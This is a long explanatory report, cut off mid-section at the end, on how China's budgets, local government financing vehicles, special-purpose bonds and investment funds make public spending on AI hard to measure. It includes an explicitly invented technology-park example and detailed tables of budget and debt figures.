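# How local financing vehicles and special bonds obscure China's public spending on AI

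## How China's public accounts are divided and where technology appears in them

China's central and local governments spend public money on artificial intelligence (AI). They pay for research, build data centres, buy shares in technology companies and own some of the companies that do the work. There is no official total for this spending because Chinese budgets have no line for AI. Some of the money also bypasses the budgets through channels such as local government financing vehicles (LGFVs) and government investment funds. LGFVs are companies owned by local governments that borrow and build on their behalf. Government investment funds start with public money and buy shares in companies. Estimating what the Chinese state spends on AI, or judging whether a large, centrally directed AI effort could go unnoticed, requires knowing which accounts exist and what goes into each.

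### The four budgets

Each March the Ministry of Finance presents four budgets to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The planned amounts below come from the ministry's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), which the congress approved on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The descriptions draw on *China's Local Governments* (Kumar, 2025), a brief from the Takshashila Institution in India.

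| Budget | Main income | Main uses | Planned spending, 2026 (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public budget | Taxes and fees | Public services, administration, defence, research | 30.01 |
| Government fund budget | Land sales and bonds for specific purposes | Land preparation, infrastructure, interest | 11.87 |
| State capital operations budget | A share of the profits of state-owned enterprises | Capital and subsidies for those enterprises | 0.29 |
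| Social insurance fund budget | Premiums and government subsidies | Pensions and medical insurance | 11.81 |

These totals overlap, so adding them counts some money twice. The social insurance funds expect 3.11 trillion yuan of government subsidies in 2026, and the state capital budget will transfer 530 billion yuan to the general public budget. Some land revenue also moves into the general budget. The economist Christine Wong, in *From growth engine to fiscal drag*, cites a former finance minister's 2023 statement that 15% of local government fund revenue went there each year. The state capital budget is also much narrower than its name suggests. It covers the profits that state-owned enterprises hand over and the capital they receive, while their own investments appear only in their company accounts.

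In 2025, local governments accounted for 24.4 trillion of the 28.7 trillion yuan spent under the general public budget, or 85%. They did not raise all of this money themselves, as they received 10.2 trillion yuan in transfers from the central government. Each local government draws up its own budget and submits it to its own people's congress, and the local projections in the March report are the ministry's preliminary calculations.

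The detail is therefore spread across thousands of separate local documents. One example is Quanzhou Municipal Government's *2025年度泉州市决算收支表*, the final accounts of a city in Fujian province. It has 28 tables: nine on the general public budget, fourteen on the other three budgets and five on debt and bonds. The last table covers the projects that bonds paid for. No table is devoted to the borrowing or spending of companies the city owns.

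### From the headline deficit to the broad one

The government's announced deficit covers only the general public budget. For 2026 the ministry expects revenue of 22.07 trillion yuan. It adds 2.05 trillion from other budgets, reserves and money left over from earlier years, then subtracts the total from planned spending of 30.01 trillion, leaving a deficit of 5.89 trillion yuan, or about 4% of GDP. Without the extra 2.05 trillion, the deficit would be 7.94 trillion, or roughly 5.5% of GDP.

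The government fund budget, by contrast, balances exactly on paper. Its planned spending is 11.87 trillion yuan and its own income only 5.81 trillion. Bonds supply nearly all the rest:

- 4.4 trillion yuan from special-purpose bonds, which provincial-level governments sell for projects meant to earn the money that repays them;
- 1.3 trillion from ultra-long special treasury bonds, which the central government sells for named national purposes, with terms of 20 years or more;
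- 0.3 trillion from central bonds that put new capital into state-owned banks.

The ministry counts the proceeds as part of the budget's total revenue, so the headline deficit excludes this 6 trillion yuan of borrowing, which is slightly larger than the deficit itself. Kumar calls the special-purpose bonds "debt masquerading as revenue" and calculates that counting them as debt and subtracting the surpluses of the two smaller budgets doubles the local deficit for 2024, from 1.8% to 3.6% of GDP. The bonds appear openly in the same March report, but a reader who looks only at the announced deficit misses about half of the official borrowing.

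Anyone can combine the four budgets from the published figures. In the plans for 2026, the general public budget has a shortfall of 7.94 trillion yuan and the government fund budget one of 6.06 trillion, before any borrowing. The state capital and social insurance budgets have surpluses of 0.50 and 1.27 trillion. The combined shortfall is 12.2 trillion yuan, or 8.4% of the GDP that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projects for the year. *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), gives a figure of just over 8%. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), which uses somewhat different adjustments, gives 8.7%.

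The IMF's "augmented" measure also counts LGFVs and government investment funds as part of government. On this measure the deficit was 14.3% of GDP in 2025 and will be 14.2% in 2026, about three and a half times the headline figure. The difference between 8.7% and 14.2% is about 8 trillion yuan a year, none of which appears in the four budgets. BOFIT's *China's public sector deficit set to rise this year* (2025) gives a rough idea of what makes up this difference, citing earlier IMF estimates for 2025 of nearly 4% of GDP for LGFVs and nearly 2% for the investment funds.

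The last step is much less certain than the others. The ministry publishes the bonds and the four budgets, but the IMF has to estimate the rest, and it defines an LGFV far more broadly than the ministry does. BOFIT also warned in 2025 that LGFV borrowing is very difficult to forecast. Confusingly, BOFIT uses "off-budget" for both special bonds and LGFV debt. A special-purpose bond is outside the headline deficit but is officially recorded, in cases like Quanzhou's down to the project. An LGFV's bank loan is off-budget in the strict sense that no government budget includes it.

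The 8 trillion yuan shows how much public activity the budgets leave out, but not how much of that activity involves AI. A deficit measures borrowing for all purposes, and a great deal of local borrowing pays for roads, railways and other infrastructure.

### Science and technology in the budget

Governments report spending in the general public budget by purpose. This functional classification has more than 20 major categories, including education, defence, industry, and science and technology, as the Berlin think tank MERICS explains in *China's 2026 budget prioritizes technology, reveals stretched public finances* (2026). Each category has a three-digit code, and the levels below it have longer codes.

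The 2026 budget of the Jingdezhen Science and Technology Bureau, in a small city in Jiangxi province, uses nested codes. Code 206 is science and technology, 20601 is the management of science and technology, and 2060101 is the office's running costs. The bureau budgets 5.63 million yuan under code 206, with 3.62 million for running costs and 2.01 million for applied research (20603). The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission budgets 5.02 billion yuan under the same code for 2026, but its headings are no more specific: management, basic research, applied research, technology research and development, facilities and services, popular science, exchanges and "other". A grant for training a language model could go under at least three of these.

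Central government spending on science and technology was 387.7 billion yuan in 2025, and the Ministry of Finance plans 426.42 billion for 2026. This 10% increase is the fastest among the major categories, according to Wang (2026) in *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*, who puts central spending in 2008 at about 107.7 billion. Liu (2026), in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*, reports from ministry data that central and local spending together came to 1,206.2 billion yuan in 2025, up 4.8%. Local governments therefore accounted for about 818 billion yuan, or 68%, and the planned 10% rise applies to only about a third of the spending. The ministry does not publish national spending targets by category, as MERICS points out, so there is no matching national figure for 2026.

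The ministry's written descriptions are hardly more specific. Liu's *财政部:坚持把科技作为重点领域予以优先保障* summarises its half-year report for 2025, which describes the central money as going to basic research, national laboratories and "core technologies". The March 2026 report names embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines) as an industry for the state to foster, but gives no sum for it.

Much of the 1.2 trillion yuan has nothing to do with AI, but the total is still not an upper limit for public spending on AI, because such spending can also fall under other categories: a university laboratory under education, a face-recognition system for the police under public security, a subsidy to a chip factory under industry. National spending on resource extraction and industry rose by 78% between 2019 and 2024, by MERICS's count, while science and technology spending rose by 27% between 2019 and 2025. The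 1.2 trillion figure also covers only the general public budget. In 2025 the Shanghai commission received 9.4 billion yuan from that budget and a further 432 million from the government fund budget, according to its final accounts, *上海市科学技术委员会（本级）2025年度决算*.

### Why AI spending is hard to see

AI spending can be hidden because it is off-budget, because its label does not mention AI, or because the state withholds it as secret. People often confuse these reasons, and an analyst who does so will look for the spending in the wrong place.

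Off-budget money has to be traced through the accounts of companies, banks and funds. In September 2025, the central government launched a 500 billion yuan investment programme through its three policy banks (state banks that lend for government purposes). BOFIT's *Local government borrowing drives growth in China's aggregate financing* (2025) lists AI among the programme's targets, along with the digital economy, the green transition, logistics and industrial parks. The first project to receive money was an intercity railway. A programme can list AI as a target and spend the money on something else, so counting all 500 billion yuan as AI funding would be a serious mistake.

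Budget labels can make AI spending hard to identify even when a government publishes everything it is supposed to. Shanghai Municipal Government's *2025年科技创新计划专项资金分配结果* divides an innovation fund of 4.54 billion yuan among nine headings. The largest, at 1.59 billion, is for research on key core technologies; others cover basic research, new research institutions, company support and the training of scientists. Several headings may well include AI projects, but only a list of individual projects could settle that. The headings sort money by type of activity rather than by field, so they do not mention AI, biotechnology or quantum computing.

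Secrecy is harder to deal with, because reclassifying cannot recover figures the state has not published. The central budget for 2026 gives defence as a single sum, 1,909.6 billion yuan, and military AI could be a tiny or a substantial part of it. Withheld spending sometimes leaves an undisclosed remainder, the part of a published total that no published item explains. However, a gap in a document is weak evidence of secrecy on its own. In the Shanghai commission's accounts for 2025, the sections on its main functions and organisation contain only the word "omitted", and the details could have been left out for discretion or to save time.

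### What counts as AI spending

Even if every account were public, the total for AI spending would depend on what was counted. The narrowest count would include only research grants, which are closest to what the science and technology category covers. A wider count would add computing centres, which are data centres with chips for training or running AI models, but these also need land, buildings and power lines that a local government might have paid for anyway. Chips are also hard to count, because those inside a computing centre are already part of its cost, and support for a chip manufacturer also benefits makers of phones and cars.

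Buying shares in companies is different again, because the government gets an asset it may later sell. Central spending in the state capital budget fell by 16.6% in 2025, which the Ministry of Finance attributes mainly to the redemption of some of the capital in government investment funds. Money returned from earlier investments therefore reduced the spending figure for the year. A total that counts only new share purchases will be higher than one that subtracts what the state took out.

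Measures of public spending on AI also depend on who counts as the state. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) cites an estimate, from research led by Zhang Yu of Renmin University, that China's leading technology companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. That group includes Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which are private, and the three big telecoms operators, which are state-owned. The operators' share could be counted as either public spending on AI or ordinary corporate investment. The article lists this figure alongside 3.27 trillion yuan of outstanding bank loans to smaller technology companies and a planned state fund meant to draw in nearly one trillion yuan of regional and private capital. These amounts are not comparable, because the loans built up over years, the fund's trillion is a target, and neither is confined to AI.

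Adding such figures together also risks counting the same money more than once. Suppose a city sells a bond and puts one billion yuan into an investment fund, the fund buys shares in a data-centre company, and the company spends the money on a computing centre. The same billion then appears in the bond records, the fund's commitments and the company's investment. A careful count would include it once, preferably when it is spent on chips or researchers' pay, but that spending is usually the furthest removed from the published budget.

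## 1994–2014: Local governments borrow through companies they own

LGFVs, which account for most of the gap between the four budgets and the IMF's broader measure, go back to a tax reform in 1994. Until then, local governments collected and spent almost 80% of China's tax revenue. The reform gave the central government a much larger share, and the local share fell to 50% and then to 40%, according to *The Long Shadow of China's Fiscal Expansion* (Bai, Hsieh and Song, 2016). The Budget Law of the same year made it illegal for local governments to run deficits. Cities were growing fast and still had the same duties. Total government revenue had shrunk from more than 30% of GDP in 1978 to about 10% in the mid-1990s, Wong writes, and most construction had dropped out of the budget.

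Economists disagree about how far a shortage of money explains the borrowing that followed. The independent researcher Jon Sine points out in *The Rise and Fall of LGFVs* that the central government sends almost everything it collects back down as transfers, so the gap nearly disappears for the country as a whole. A particular county could still run short, because the money passes through several levels of government and may take more than a year to arrive. Bai and colleagues also found that more than 80% of transfers to richer localities were earmarked, which left those localities little say over how to use the money. The economist Lan Xiaohuan, whom Sine cites, blames spending, arguing that local governments had taken on too many roles in developing the economy. Later events give Lan some support. After 2014 local governments could legally sell bonds, yet LGFV debt was back at its earlier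 share of GDP within three years, so the ban on borrowing cannot have been the only cause.

In 1997 and 1998 the central government took away local Communist Party officials' power to appoint local bank officers, which made it harder for mayors to pressure the big state banks. But local governments had won the right to set up their own banks, partly as compensation for the tax reform. The first city commercial bank opened in 1995, and two decades later there were more than 130. Many lent to LGFVs, so a city could influence both the borrower and the lender.

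### How an LGFV borrows and builds

Local governments had already used trust and investment companies to raise money from investors, from the 1980s until a wave of defaults in the mid-1990s (Shih and Elkobi, 2023, *Local Government Debt Dynamics in China*). Shanghai set up a company to borrow for city works in 1992. The model that spread across the country came from Wuhu, a city in Anhui province. In 1998, officials there and the state-owned China Development Bank created a construction company that, unlike earlier ones, borrowed against land.

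China's central bank wrote the first official definition of a local financing vehicle in 2009, according to *加快城投公司转型,化解地方债务风险,维护地方金融安全* (Zhou, Chen and Yang). It describes an entity that a government controls and supplies with land, shares, fees or other assets, or with promises of subsidies and guarantees, so that the entity qualifies for credit. The definition does not depend on what the entity builds. The definition in Xu, Yang and Wei (2011) adds that the company raises money for government investment projects and is a separate legal person. The borrowing stays off-budget because the debt legally belongs to the company and not to the city.

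A local government first gives its LGFV capital, which can be land. Local governments control the supply of urban land and sell the rights to use it. Instead of selling a plot, a city can transfer it to its LGFV, which then has an asset on its balance sheet and collateral for bank loans. Shih and Elkobi note that the valuations were sometimes arbitrary. Some cities contributed assets that creditors would find hard to seize and sell. In its *全国政府性债务审计结果* (2013), a nationwide audit of government debt, the National Audit Office reported that 71 LGFVs had received roads, parks and reserve land worth 54.5 billion yuan as capital, after four ministries had told local governments to regularize such contributions.

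The company then borrows. In the early 2000s, bank loans made up about 90% of LGFV liabilities, and bonds and trust loans became important later. Lenders cared less about the company's income than about the city behind it. Local governments generally had no legal power to guarantee the debt, but auditors found 336 billion yuan of irregular guarantees in 2013. Clarke (2016), in *The Law of China's Local Government Debt Crisis*, found that creditors who tried to enforce such guarantees in court always failed and recovered at most half of their claim. He also found that nearly all recent LGFV bond prospectuses stated that the bonds carried no security. Investors kept buying the bonds because they expected cities to rescue their companies anyway. As a result, interest rates were too low for the risk, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *The ABCs of LGFVs* (2024).

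The LGFV uses the money to build what the city wants. Often it first prepares land for sale by moving residents out, levelling the ground and connecting roads, water, electricity, drainage, heating, telecoms and gas. The city can then sell housing plots at high prices. Sine explains that the city tends to sell industrial plots cheaply because a factory will pay taxes for years.

Few of these projects earn enough to repay their loans, so the company depends on land sales, subsidies from the city or new borrowing. At the end of 2012, local governments had promised to repay 37% of the debt they were directly responsible for with land revenue. The LGFVs themselves rely even more on new debt, which pays for 80% to 90% of their spending each year, according to Sine.

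### The stimulus of 2008

Local governments borrowed fairly little through LGFVs before the global financial crisis, and only 17 issued bonds in 2006. In November 2008, the central government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about 11% of annual GDP, and encouraged local governments to pay for it through LGFVs.

To see how much of the programme went through the budgets, Bai and colleagues compared the plan with published spending in 2009 and 2010. They assumed that without a stimulus each category of spending would have kept its share of GDP, and they counted anything above that as stimulus. This came to 1.07 trillion yuan, almost all of it local. They estimated off-balance-sheet spending, most of it through LGFVs, at another 2.81 trillion. The budgets therefore left out roughly 70% of a publicly announced programme. The official deficit rose only slightly, from an average of 1.4%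 of GDP in 2000–2008 to 2%. The spending did show up in the national statistics, where investment rose by about 4% of GDP.

Bank lending to LGFVs grew by 70.4% in 2009, to 7.38 trillion yuan, according to the head of the banking regulator, as cited in Tanaka's *地方政府の融資プラットホーム問題* (2010). By the end of 2010, the central bank counted more than 10,000 LGFVs. It said only that they had received no more than 30% of all yuan loans, which Xu and colleagues converted into an upper limit of about 14.4 trillion yuan.

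In 2010 the central government, which had encouraged this borrowing, ordered local governments to clean up their LGFVs and told banks to be more careful. But many of the stimulus loans ran for only three to five years, as VoxChina's *The Financing of Local Government in China* explains, and the companies needed new money to repay them. They raised it through bonds and shadow banking, which is credit outside the regulated channels. Sine counts 1,200 LGFVs that had issued bonds by 2010 and 1,700 by 2013. Much of the money came from household savers, through investment products that banks sold. The shift to bonds made public spending easier to trace, because a company that sells bonds to the public has to publish accounts, while one that borrows from a bank does not.

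### What the money paid for

LGFVs mainly paid for building cities. The best official evidence is the National Audit Office's 2013 audit, in which 54,400 auditors examined the debts of 7,170 LGFVs and tens of thousands of other bodies one by one. Local governments and their companies had spent 10.1 trillion yuan of the debt that governments were directly responsible for. City works took 37%, buying and preparing land 17%, and transport 14%. Industry and energy together took about 1%. The audit has no separate category for technology, and it groups science with education, culture and health, which together took 5%. These shares cover all local borrowers, and LGFVs owed a little over a third of the debt that governments were directly responsible for.

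Bai and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the stimulus plan's off-balance-sheet spending went to railways, roads, airports, water projects and power grids. The plan also set aside 0.37 trillion yuan for innovation and industrial restructuring, but they found no matching category in the published budgets and give no figure for how much of it was spent.

LGFVs also appear to have moved well beyond infrastructure. Bai and colleagues estimate that local governments' off-balance-sheet spending reached about 11% of GDP in 2014 and 2015, with only 2.4 percentage points going to infrastructure and the other 8.6 to what they call essentially private commercial projects. Sine cites a study of 4,432 LGFVs that found just 20% of their investments between 2004 and 2018 were in public goods. One of them, in a poor county in Guizhou province, had interests ranging from heating and health to retail,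 property and software.

These findings differ from the audit's because the auditors traced debt for which a government had some responsibility, while the researchers looked at everything the companies owned or spent. The commercial share is also a residual category that includes hotels and property as well as factories. It shows that a city could use an LGFV to support a favoured technology company, but it isn't evidence that many cities did. Stanford APARC's *How China's Debt-Ridden Local Governments Are Rewriting Their Economic Development Playbook* reports, from fieldwork in 2024, that local governments turned LGFVs into venture investors on a larger scale only later.

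### An invented example: a technology park

In this invented example, a city wants to build a technology park in 2011 at a cost of 3 billion yuan. The city sets up a development company and gives it land valued at 1.5 billion, plus 300 million in cash. The company borrows 1.8 billion from banks against the land and sells bonds for 900 million, which together with the cash covers the 3 billion. It spends 500 million on clearing the site, 600 million on roads and power, 1.7 billion on offices and laboratories, and 200 million on a server hall.

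Interest on the company's 2.7 billion yuan of debt, at 6%, comes to 162 million yuan a year. Tenants pay 40 million in rent and the city adds a subsidy of 60 million, so the company borrows the remaining 62 million. After five years the city sells some housing land next to the park and pays the company 1 billion for preparing it. The company uses this to repay part of its loans.

| Transaction | Amount (million yuan) | Where a government budget records it |
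|---|---|---|
| City transfers land to the company | 1,500 (no cash) | Nowhere |
| City pays in capital | 300 | General public budget, under urban and rural community affairs |
| Company takes bank loans | 1,800 | Nowhere |
| Company sells bonds | 900 | Nowhere |
| Company builds the park | 3,000 | Nowhere |
| City pays subsidies over five years | 300 | General public budget, under support for enterprises |
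| Company borrows to pay interest over five years | 310 | Nowhere |
| City pays for land preparation | 1,000 | Government fund budget, under land development |

During construction, the budget includes 300 million yuan of the park's cost, or a tenth. The city's payments total 1.6 billion yuan over the whole period, but they are spread across different years, two budgets and three labels, none of which mentions technology. Adding these payments to the park's 3 billion yuan cost would count much of the same money twice. At the end, the company still owes about 2 billion yuan, excluding interest on the extra loans.

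The proportions are plausible. The Shaanxi Provincial Audit Office's *陕西省BT、BOT、EPC等建设模式项目建设情况专项审计调查结果* (2015) covers nearly 700 projects in the province. In most of them, a builder paid first and the government bought the result later. By the end of 2013, the projects had used 136.9 billion yuan. Government budgets had supplied 17.2 billion of this, or 13%, and government borrowing had supplied 13.9 billion. Builders and companies had raised the remaining 105.8 billion.

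### What LGFVs publish

The bond would be an analyst's one good lead to the hypothetical park, because its prospectus has to state what the money is for and a company with public bonds also publishes financial statements. If the company had borrowed the whole 2.7 billion from banks, there might be no public document at all.

Most LGFVs have never sold a bond. China's banking regulator counted 11,736 LGFVs in 2021, and by Sine's count about 3,000 disclose their accounts. The other 9,000 or so have never issued bonds. They are probably smaller on average, but they can still be important in their own cities. At least one of the six LGFVs that the Reserve Bank of Australia interviewed for its study had no bonds outstanding and relied largely on bank loans. The regulators' list of LGFVs is not public, so researchers mostly use one from Wind, a Chinese data company. Wind's list tries to approximate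 the official one but includes only companies that have issued bonds.

The published accounts give a company's assets, borrowing, earnings, interest and cash flow, which help readers judge whether it can pay its debts. They show much less about what the company built, especially when it is a group. Sine reports that Zunyi Road and Bridge, an LGFV in Guizhou, has at least ten subsidiaries. The largest fully owns at least ten more companies, including a funeral service, a water company and a leasing firm. One company in such a group may borrow money and then lend it to another, so the money is not always spent on the bond's stated purpose. From 2013 the volume of LGFV bonds also rose quickly as the stimulus loans fell due, and a bond that repays an old loan reveals little about what that loan paid for.

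To work out what LGFVs do, Shih and Elkobi sorted 43,277 LGFV bonds by issuer name, because there were too many to read one by one. They labelled 500 by hand, using categories such as municipal works, transport, land and housing, and industrial and technology zones, then trained a language model to label the rest. The model scored 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, and they corrected many of the doubtful cases themselves. General municipal companies were the biggest source of growth in LGFV debt, followed by industrial and technology zones and transport. But a company with "technology zone" in its name may have built only roads and factory halls, so an analyst cannot treat borrowing in that category as spending on technology.

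### Hidden debt and total debt

In its official sense, "hidden debt" is debt that a local government is expected to repay but that is missing from its official debt figures. Reports on Chinese local finance often use the term much more broadly, for everything that LGFVs owe. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, most hidden debt arises when a government breaks the rules by guaranteeing an LGFV's loan or promising to cover a project's returns with budget money. In the invented example, the company's entire 2.7 billion yuan is LGFV debt, but only the part that the city had promised to repay would be hidden debt.

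In practice, official hidden debt is much smaller than LGFV debt. Official hidden debt was 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, according to Caixin's *China Slashes Hidden Local Government Debt by Half in Two Years* (2026), while Sine cites an IMF estimate of 60.4 trillion for interest-bearing LGFV debt that year. Hidden debt then fell to 6.5 trillion by the end of 2025, largely because local governments sold official bonds to replace it. Replacing the debt moved it into the official figures without paying it off, and most of what LGFVs owe was left out.

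The official figures can also mislead if readers add up debts that carry different obligations. In 2013 the National Audit Office sorted LGFV debt into three classes: 4.08 trillion yuan that governments had to repay, 0.88 trillion that they had guaranteed, and 2.01 trillion for which they might have to organise a rescue. It warned against simply adding the classes together, but news reports did so for local debt as a whole. DW's *China local debt soars* (2013) reached its figure of 17.9 trillion yuan this way. The auditors had found that in any year since 2007, governments had paid at most 19% of the guaranteed debt falling due and 15% of the third class. Counting the first class in full and the other two at those rates gives about 4.5 trillion yuan of LGFV debt, instead of 7 trillion.

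Outside researchers estimate LGFV debt by adding up the accounts of LGFVs that have issued bonds. Their totals depend on how many companies they include and which liabilities they count. The Reserve Bank of Australia counted only the interest-bearing debt of 2,300 companies and got around 50% of GDP. The consultancy Rhodium Group used 2,892 companies, counted unpaid bills as well, and got 59% for 2022. The IMF raised its estimate of LGFV debt in 2017 from 24.1% of GDP in its 2018 report to 32% in its 2020 report and 37% in its 2022 report. Much of this revision came in 2020, when the IMF changed its method from projecting the 2013 audit forward to adding up company accounts.

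The remaining 9,000 companies have no public accounts. Sine assumes that the fifth of LGFVs with public accounts hold four-fifths of the debt, and so raises the IMF figure by a quarter. This is a reasonable guess, but the 80:20 split is a rule of thumb, not a finding about LGFVs. Shih and Elkobi instead start with about 50 trillion yuan of bonds, including official local government bonds, and add 40 to 60 trillion yuan for loans and other credit to LGFVs. They get the upper figure by assuming that an earlier estimate for 2014 grew by 4% a year.

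| Estimate | Date | Trillion yuan | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office | June 2013 | 7.0 | Debt of 7,170 LGFVs with some government responsibility, three classes added |
| Official hidden debt, from Caixin | End of 2023 | 14.3 | Debt that local governments must repay but do not report as their own |
| IMF, from Sine | 2023 | 60.4 | Interest-bearing debt of LGFVs that have issued bonds |
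| Sine | 2023 | 75 | The IMF figure, scaled up to all LGFVs |
| Shih and Elkobi | 2023 | 90–110 | All local debt, including official bonds |

Clarke objects to counting LGFV debt as government debt when no government has a legal or moral duty to repay it. The objection is fair as to who owes the money, but it matters less for measuring what the state does, because a city that owns a company and chooses its projects directs the spending either way. The accumulation of debt over time is a bigger problem for that purpose. The 60 trillion yuan includes borrowing for roads from 2009 and loans that companies took out to repay earlier loans, so an analyst could not use even a perfect total to work out how much LGFVs spent in a given year, or on what.

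## 2014–2024: Special-purpose bonds and government investment funds

In 2014 the central government set out to replace borrowing through LGFVs with borrowing that appears in official accounts. A revised Budget Law allowed provincial-level governments to sell bonds, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued new rules on local debt. Special-purpose bonds became the main legal channel for local borrowing. By 2026 local governments owed 40.2 trillion yuan on these bonds, 69% of their official debt, according to the rating agency Dagong's review *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望* (曹, 2026).

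Government investment funds spread in the same years. In *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021) date the boom to 2015–2018 and attribute it partly to new restrictions on other local spending. A city that could no longer borrow freely through its companies could still put some budget money into a fund and ask other investors to add to it.

### From the national quota to a bond sale

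Under the Shanghai Finance Bureau's *上海市地方政府专项债券项目资金绩效管理办法* (2021), which follows national rules, a project must both serve the public interest and earn income to qualify for a special bond.

The government announces a national quota for special bonds each March. The 2026 quota is 4.4 trillion yuan, the same as in 2025. Some of it does not fund projects, because local governments may also use it to replace hidden debt and pay overdue bills. The central government divides the quota among the provinces according to their debt risk, finances, management and demand for projects, and favours places with projects ready to start. Rich provinces do well under these criteria. By 曹's figures, Guangdong, Shandong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Sichuan sold 52% of all new special bonds between January and 20 June 2026.

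Cities and counties generally cannot sell the bonds themselves. They propose projects to the province, which sells the bonds and lends them the proceeds. The Ministry of Finance set out the main rules in *关于试点发展项目收益与融资自求平衡的地方政府专项债券品种的通知* (2017), starting with land purchases and toll roads and encouraging provinces to try other fields. Fourteen provinces now approve their own projects under a pilot scheme, and they sold 83% of the new bonds in the first half of 2026.

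One bond can pay for many projects. 福建省财政厅's *2026年第二批福建省政府专项债券募投项目情况表* (2026), a table from Fujian's finance department, lists 19 land purchases across the province funded by one five-year bond of 6.18 billion yuan. That bond's name mentions land, but many other recent Fujian bonds have names such as "high-quality development special bond (ninth issue)", which could cover almost anything, so an analyst needs the project list.

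### The project papers

The 2017 notice requires each project to produce enough steady cash income to cover all principal and interest. A government may not use one project's income to repay another project's bond, but it may sell a new special bond if the income arrives late.

Applicants use an implementation plan to show that they meet this rule. The notice includes an outline for the plan, which covers the project, its cost, the funding already in place, what it will charge and who will pay, the bond money it needs each year, and the risks. An independent firm must assess the forecasts of income and repayment. The finance department then publishes the project information on its website.

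A law firm also checks the application against the rules. *关于中牟县郑州国际文化创意产业园8#安置区建设项目的法律意见书* (2020), a legal opinion by 北京市盈科（郑州）律师事务所, relies on the Budget Law, the State Council's 2014 rules and several later notices. The project belongs to an "international cultural and creative industry park" near Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, but the bond pays for resettlement housing.

The financial assessment is usually the most useful of the three papers because it contains a full cost table. The name of the Tianjian Lake *zhilianwang* park, in Zhengzhou's high-tech zone, suggests public spending on AI, since *zhilianwang* means roughly "internet of intelligent things". The accounting firm Hexin assessed the project in *郑州天健湖智联网产业园（南区）项目收益与融资自求平衡专项评价报告*. The park costs 1.94 billion yuan, of which special bonds are to supply 1.1 billion and local budgets the rest. Offices account for 673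 million, an underground car park for 335 million, land for 234 million, a hotel for 101 million and shops for 82 million. "Intelligent systems" cost 12 million, or 0.6% of the total. All the equipment together costs 79 million, most of it for power supply.

The park's income comes from rent, service charges and parking. Hexin assumes that the park will be 65% full in its first year and 95% full from the fourth. On those assumptions, the park would earn 2.28 billion yuan after costs over 15 years, 1.36 times the 1.68 billion due in principal and interest. Net income could therefore fall about 26% short of the forecast and still cover the debt payments.

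The reliability of this ratio depends on the assumptions behind it. Hexin uses an interest rate of 4.5%, which looks cautious, since Fujian's 15-year special bonds paid between 2.2% and 2.6% in 2024. Its assumed occupancy rates for the first three years are also lower than those of two comparable parks. But 95% occupancy for more than a decade is optimistic for any office park, and the forecast includes a full year of rent in the same year as the last bond sales. The assessment also relies on documents from the company seeking the money. The accountants assume these documents are genuine and explicitly give no audit opinion.

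The repayment rule also affects which technology projects special bonds can support. An office block for AI companies can earn rent, but basic research or training a language model produces no comparable income to pledge for repayment. Local governments therefore have a reason to present technology policy as property development. Special bonds for computing centres, which can charge their users, and for investment funds became important from 2024.

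### How the money reaches the builder

After a province sells the bonds, it passes the money to the city or county, which enters it in the government fund budget. For land projects, the Ministry of Finance's *地方政府土地储备专项债券管理办法（试行）* (2017) requires that budget to include the bond proceeds, the spending, the interest, the repayment and the cost of issuing the bonds.

Hexin's assessment of a second Zhengzhou project, a "smart electrical" industrial park in Shangjie district, describes how the money is then paid out and repaid. The body in charge of the park applies to the local finance bureau for money as construction advances, and the bureau reviews each request before paying. Once the park has tenants, the same body collects the income and hands it to the bureau. The bureau sets aside the principal and interest and sends them up through the higher levels of government to the province.

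The same document prohibits spending the money on, among other things, wages, office costs, government buildings, subsidies to companies, property development, and ordinary production lines or equipment for businesses. A city could therefore use a special bond to build a factory hall for a chip company, but not to buy the company's machines.

The builder at Shangjie is a government committee, but in many other cases it is a company that the local government owns. The Tianjian Lake park belongs to a subsidiary of the high-tech zone's state-owned investment group. A network of sensors in Fuzhou, the capital of Fujian, belongs to a company with *chengtou* ("urban investment") in its name, the usual Chinese term for an LGFV. The bond money can thus go to the kind of company that special bonds were supposed to replace, although the government now owes the debt and reports it. The 2017 notice also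 forbids local governments to offer the assets behind a special bond as security for an LGFV's borrowing.

The budget can still leave out most of a project's cost. Chinese rules require the owner of a construction project to fund a minimum share of its cost before borrowing the rest. This share, called project capital, is 20% at Tianjian Lake. Since 2019 the central government has let local governments use special bond money as project capital in certain fields. If a project costs 1 billion yuan and a special bond supplies the required 200 million, the project company can borrow the other 800 million from banks. The government fund budget then includes the 200 million but not the bank loans.

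Official forms do allow for this. Fujian's 2026 table has a column for bond money used as capital, although it is empty for all 19 land purchases. A reporting form on the Ministry of Transport's website, *专项债券项目投资及资金还款情况表*, separates bond money from "matching market financing". It also has a place for each project's actual spending on equipment. That figure would help in looking for AI chips, but the papers from the time of the sale contain only estimates.

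### Project codes, labels and changes of use

Records of special bonds can be very detailed. Fujian's finance department has published a list, *福建省新增地方政府专项债券用途调整明细表*, of 127 cases in which it moved bond money from one project to another. Each row gives the bond, its interest rate and the unspent amount, then the name, code, field, supervising department and builder of each project.

A typical project code begins with six digits for the place and two that appear to stand for the year. Researchers can use the code to follow one project through several bonds. For example, a park for Fujian–Taiwan cooperation on integrated circuits received a total of 55.5 million yuan in six of the 127 transfers, all under the same code. Most of this money came from the renovation of old housing estates and from another technology park. But some projects have codes in a different format, some have two codes,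 and the 2026 table of land purchases has none, so linking records from different years often means matching names by hand.

The code identifies a project without describing it, so the label for its field matters more to anyone searching for AI. One of the most common labels in the list is "industrial park infrastructure", which has the number 0802 where officials filled one in. It covers all of the following:

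| Project | Supervising department | Builder |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuit park, Fuzhou | District transport bureau | Transport construction company |
| Facilities for a flexible-electronics laboratory, Fuzhou | Construction bureau of the high-tech zone | The zone's investment company |
| Deep-sea fishing base, Lianjiang | County fisheries bureau | Marine investment company |
| School-uniform production base, Hui'an | Economic zone committee | The same committee |
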